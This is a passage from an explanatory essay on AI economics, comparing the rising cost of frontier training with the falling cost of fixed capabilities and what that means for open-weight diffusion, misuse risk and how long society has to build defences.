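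The delay grows if the leader keeps raising its budget. Epoch AI found that the cost of training leading language models has risen about 3.5x a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times. At that rate, if the smaller company's budget stays at $50 million, its delay grows by about seven months every year (ln 3.5 / ln 7.8 = 0.61 years).

Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that change the size or value of a leader's advantage. Followers can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a useful advantage. Leaders can pull further ahead if they keep their methods secret or design their own chips. In fields where only relative performance counts, such as stock trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot.

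### Open-weight models

Most customers never train a model but can use a new capability as soon as its developer sells access. The developer can still monitor them and refuse dangerous requests. When a developer publishes a model's parameters instead, other people no longer have to pay for the training, and nobody can take the model back. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat such a release as immediate and irreversible diffusion.

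The lag between the best proprietary and open-weight models is a useful measure of how long a capability stays under its developer's control. On the Artificial Analysis index of summer 2026, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50, while the best proprietary models scored between 62 and 66. Converting this gap into months would require knowing when a proprietary model first scored 50 on the same version of the index, but Artificial Analysis changes the tasks too often for old and new scores to be comparable. DeepSeek also offers a larger model, V4 Pro, so this gap probably overstates the proprietary models' lead.

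Tabarrok argues that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers are also making each level of performance cheaper. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna supports this, since it matched the February record on the Capabilities Index within five months. But OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% when DeepSeek V4 Pro was better value, so competition from open-weight models may partly explain why the leaders' prices fall.

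Smaller developers cannot easily make up for less training with longer reasoning. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. Larger models have a particular advantage on long, hard tasks. A smaller developer could still use longer reasoning to demonstrate a capability early, but each use would be expensive.

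Access can also be unequal among customers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord says that the period in which everyone could use the same best model is ending. His example is an OpenAI subscription that costs ten times as much as the ordinary one.

### How long does society have to adapt?

The two effects lead to an argument about dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping to design biological weapons:

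1. The developers that spend the most usually discover a new capability first.
2. The cost of reaching it then falls, so many others can obtain it later.
3. Rules that apply to a few large developers do not control those others.
4. Building defences takes time.

Governments and companies therefore have limited time to prepare, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. They recommend that leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, tell governments what they find and avoid publishing the parameters of dangerous models.

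Price trends give a rough idea of how quickly a capability becomes cheap to use. If an AI system can first do a dangerous task at a cost of $10,000, the cost would fall to $100 in about 17 months on the average path for newly reached benchmark scores. It would take about three years and seven months at the slower rate on SWE-bench Verified.

But misuse may depend less on the price of inference than on other barriers. A criminal who expects to earn a million dollars from an attack would already pay $10,000 for the inference it requires. If the developer blocks such requests, the attacker has to wait for a model without those safeguards. The length of that wait depends on training costs and on whether model parameters are published or stolen. Cheap inference matters more for attacks that need many attempts or many agents. Dangerous tasks may also need equipment and materials that AI does not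 make cheaper.

High spending can reveal a capability before it becomes cheap. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier describes how rising costs at the top and falling costs at a fixed level of capability together pose a challenge for evaluation. If evaluators test a model with 100 times the usual budget, they see early what ordinary users may be able to afford about 17 months later. Evaluators who test only with ordinary budgets lose most of that warning.

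The counter-argument is that the first developers also gain from greater efficiency. By the time a capability is cheap enough for attackers, these developers have better models and enough chips to run many more copies. They could, for example, find and fix security flaws in important software before weaker models can find them.

Whether this works depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues think the lead could be very useful in cybersecurity, but that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biotechnology, where a better model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. A performance lead also lengthens the critical period only if defenders use it. They may be slow to do so, and they need permission to act, including access to the networks they are supposed to protect.

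### Confusing the two costs

In all three debates, people quote the falling cost of a fixed capability as if it applied to the best available AI, or the rising cost of the best AI as if it applied to a fixed capability.

In the debate about a slowdown, the 13x annual fall in cost does not rule out that budgets could limit the best performance AI reaches. Gundlach and colleagues warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Looking only at those models can lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that today's best capabilities will remain unaffordable.

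The same confusion inflates estimates of the AI workforce available for self-accelerating research. Anthropic was running roughly 30,000 agents in September 2026. Multiplying by 13 would give 390,000 a year later, but at the 3.2x algorithmic rate the same chips could run only about 96,000 agents of the same quality. If Anthropic moved them all to a new model that needed three times as much computation per agent, the number would fall to about 32,000.

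In the debate about how AI capabilities spread, people can draw the wrong conclusion from either cost trend. The cost of copying a given capability falls quickly, so a dangerous one may spread beyond a few rich companies even though leading developers' training costs are rising 3.5x a year. But the falling cost doesn't mean that small developers are about to catch up with the leaders, who can use the same savings to train better models.
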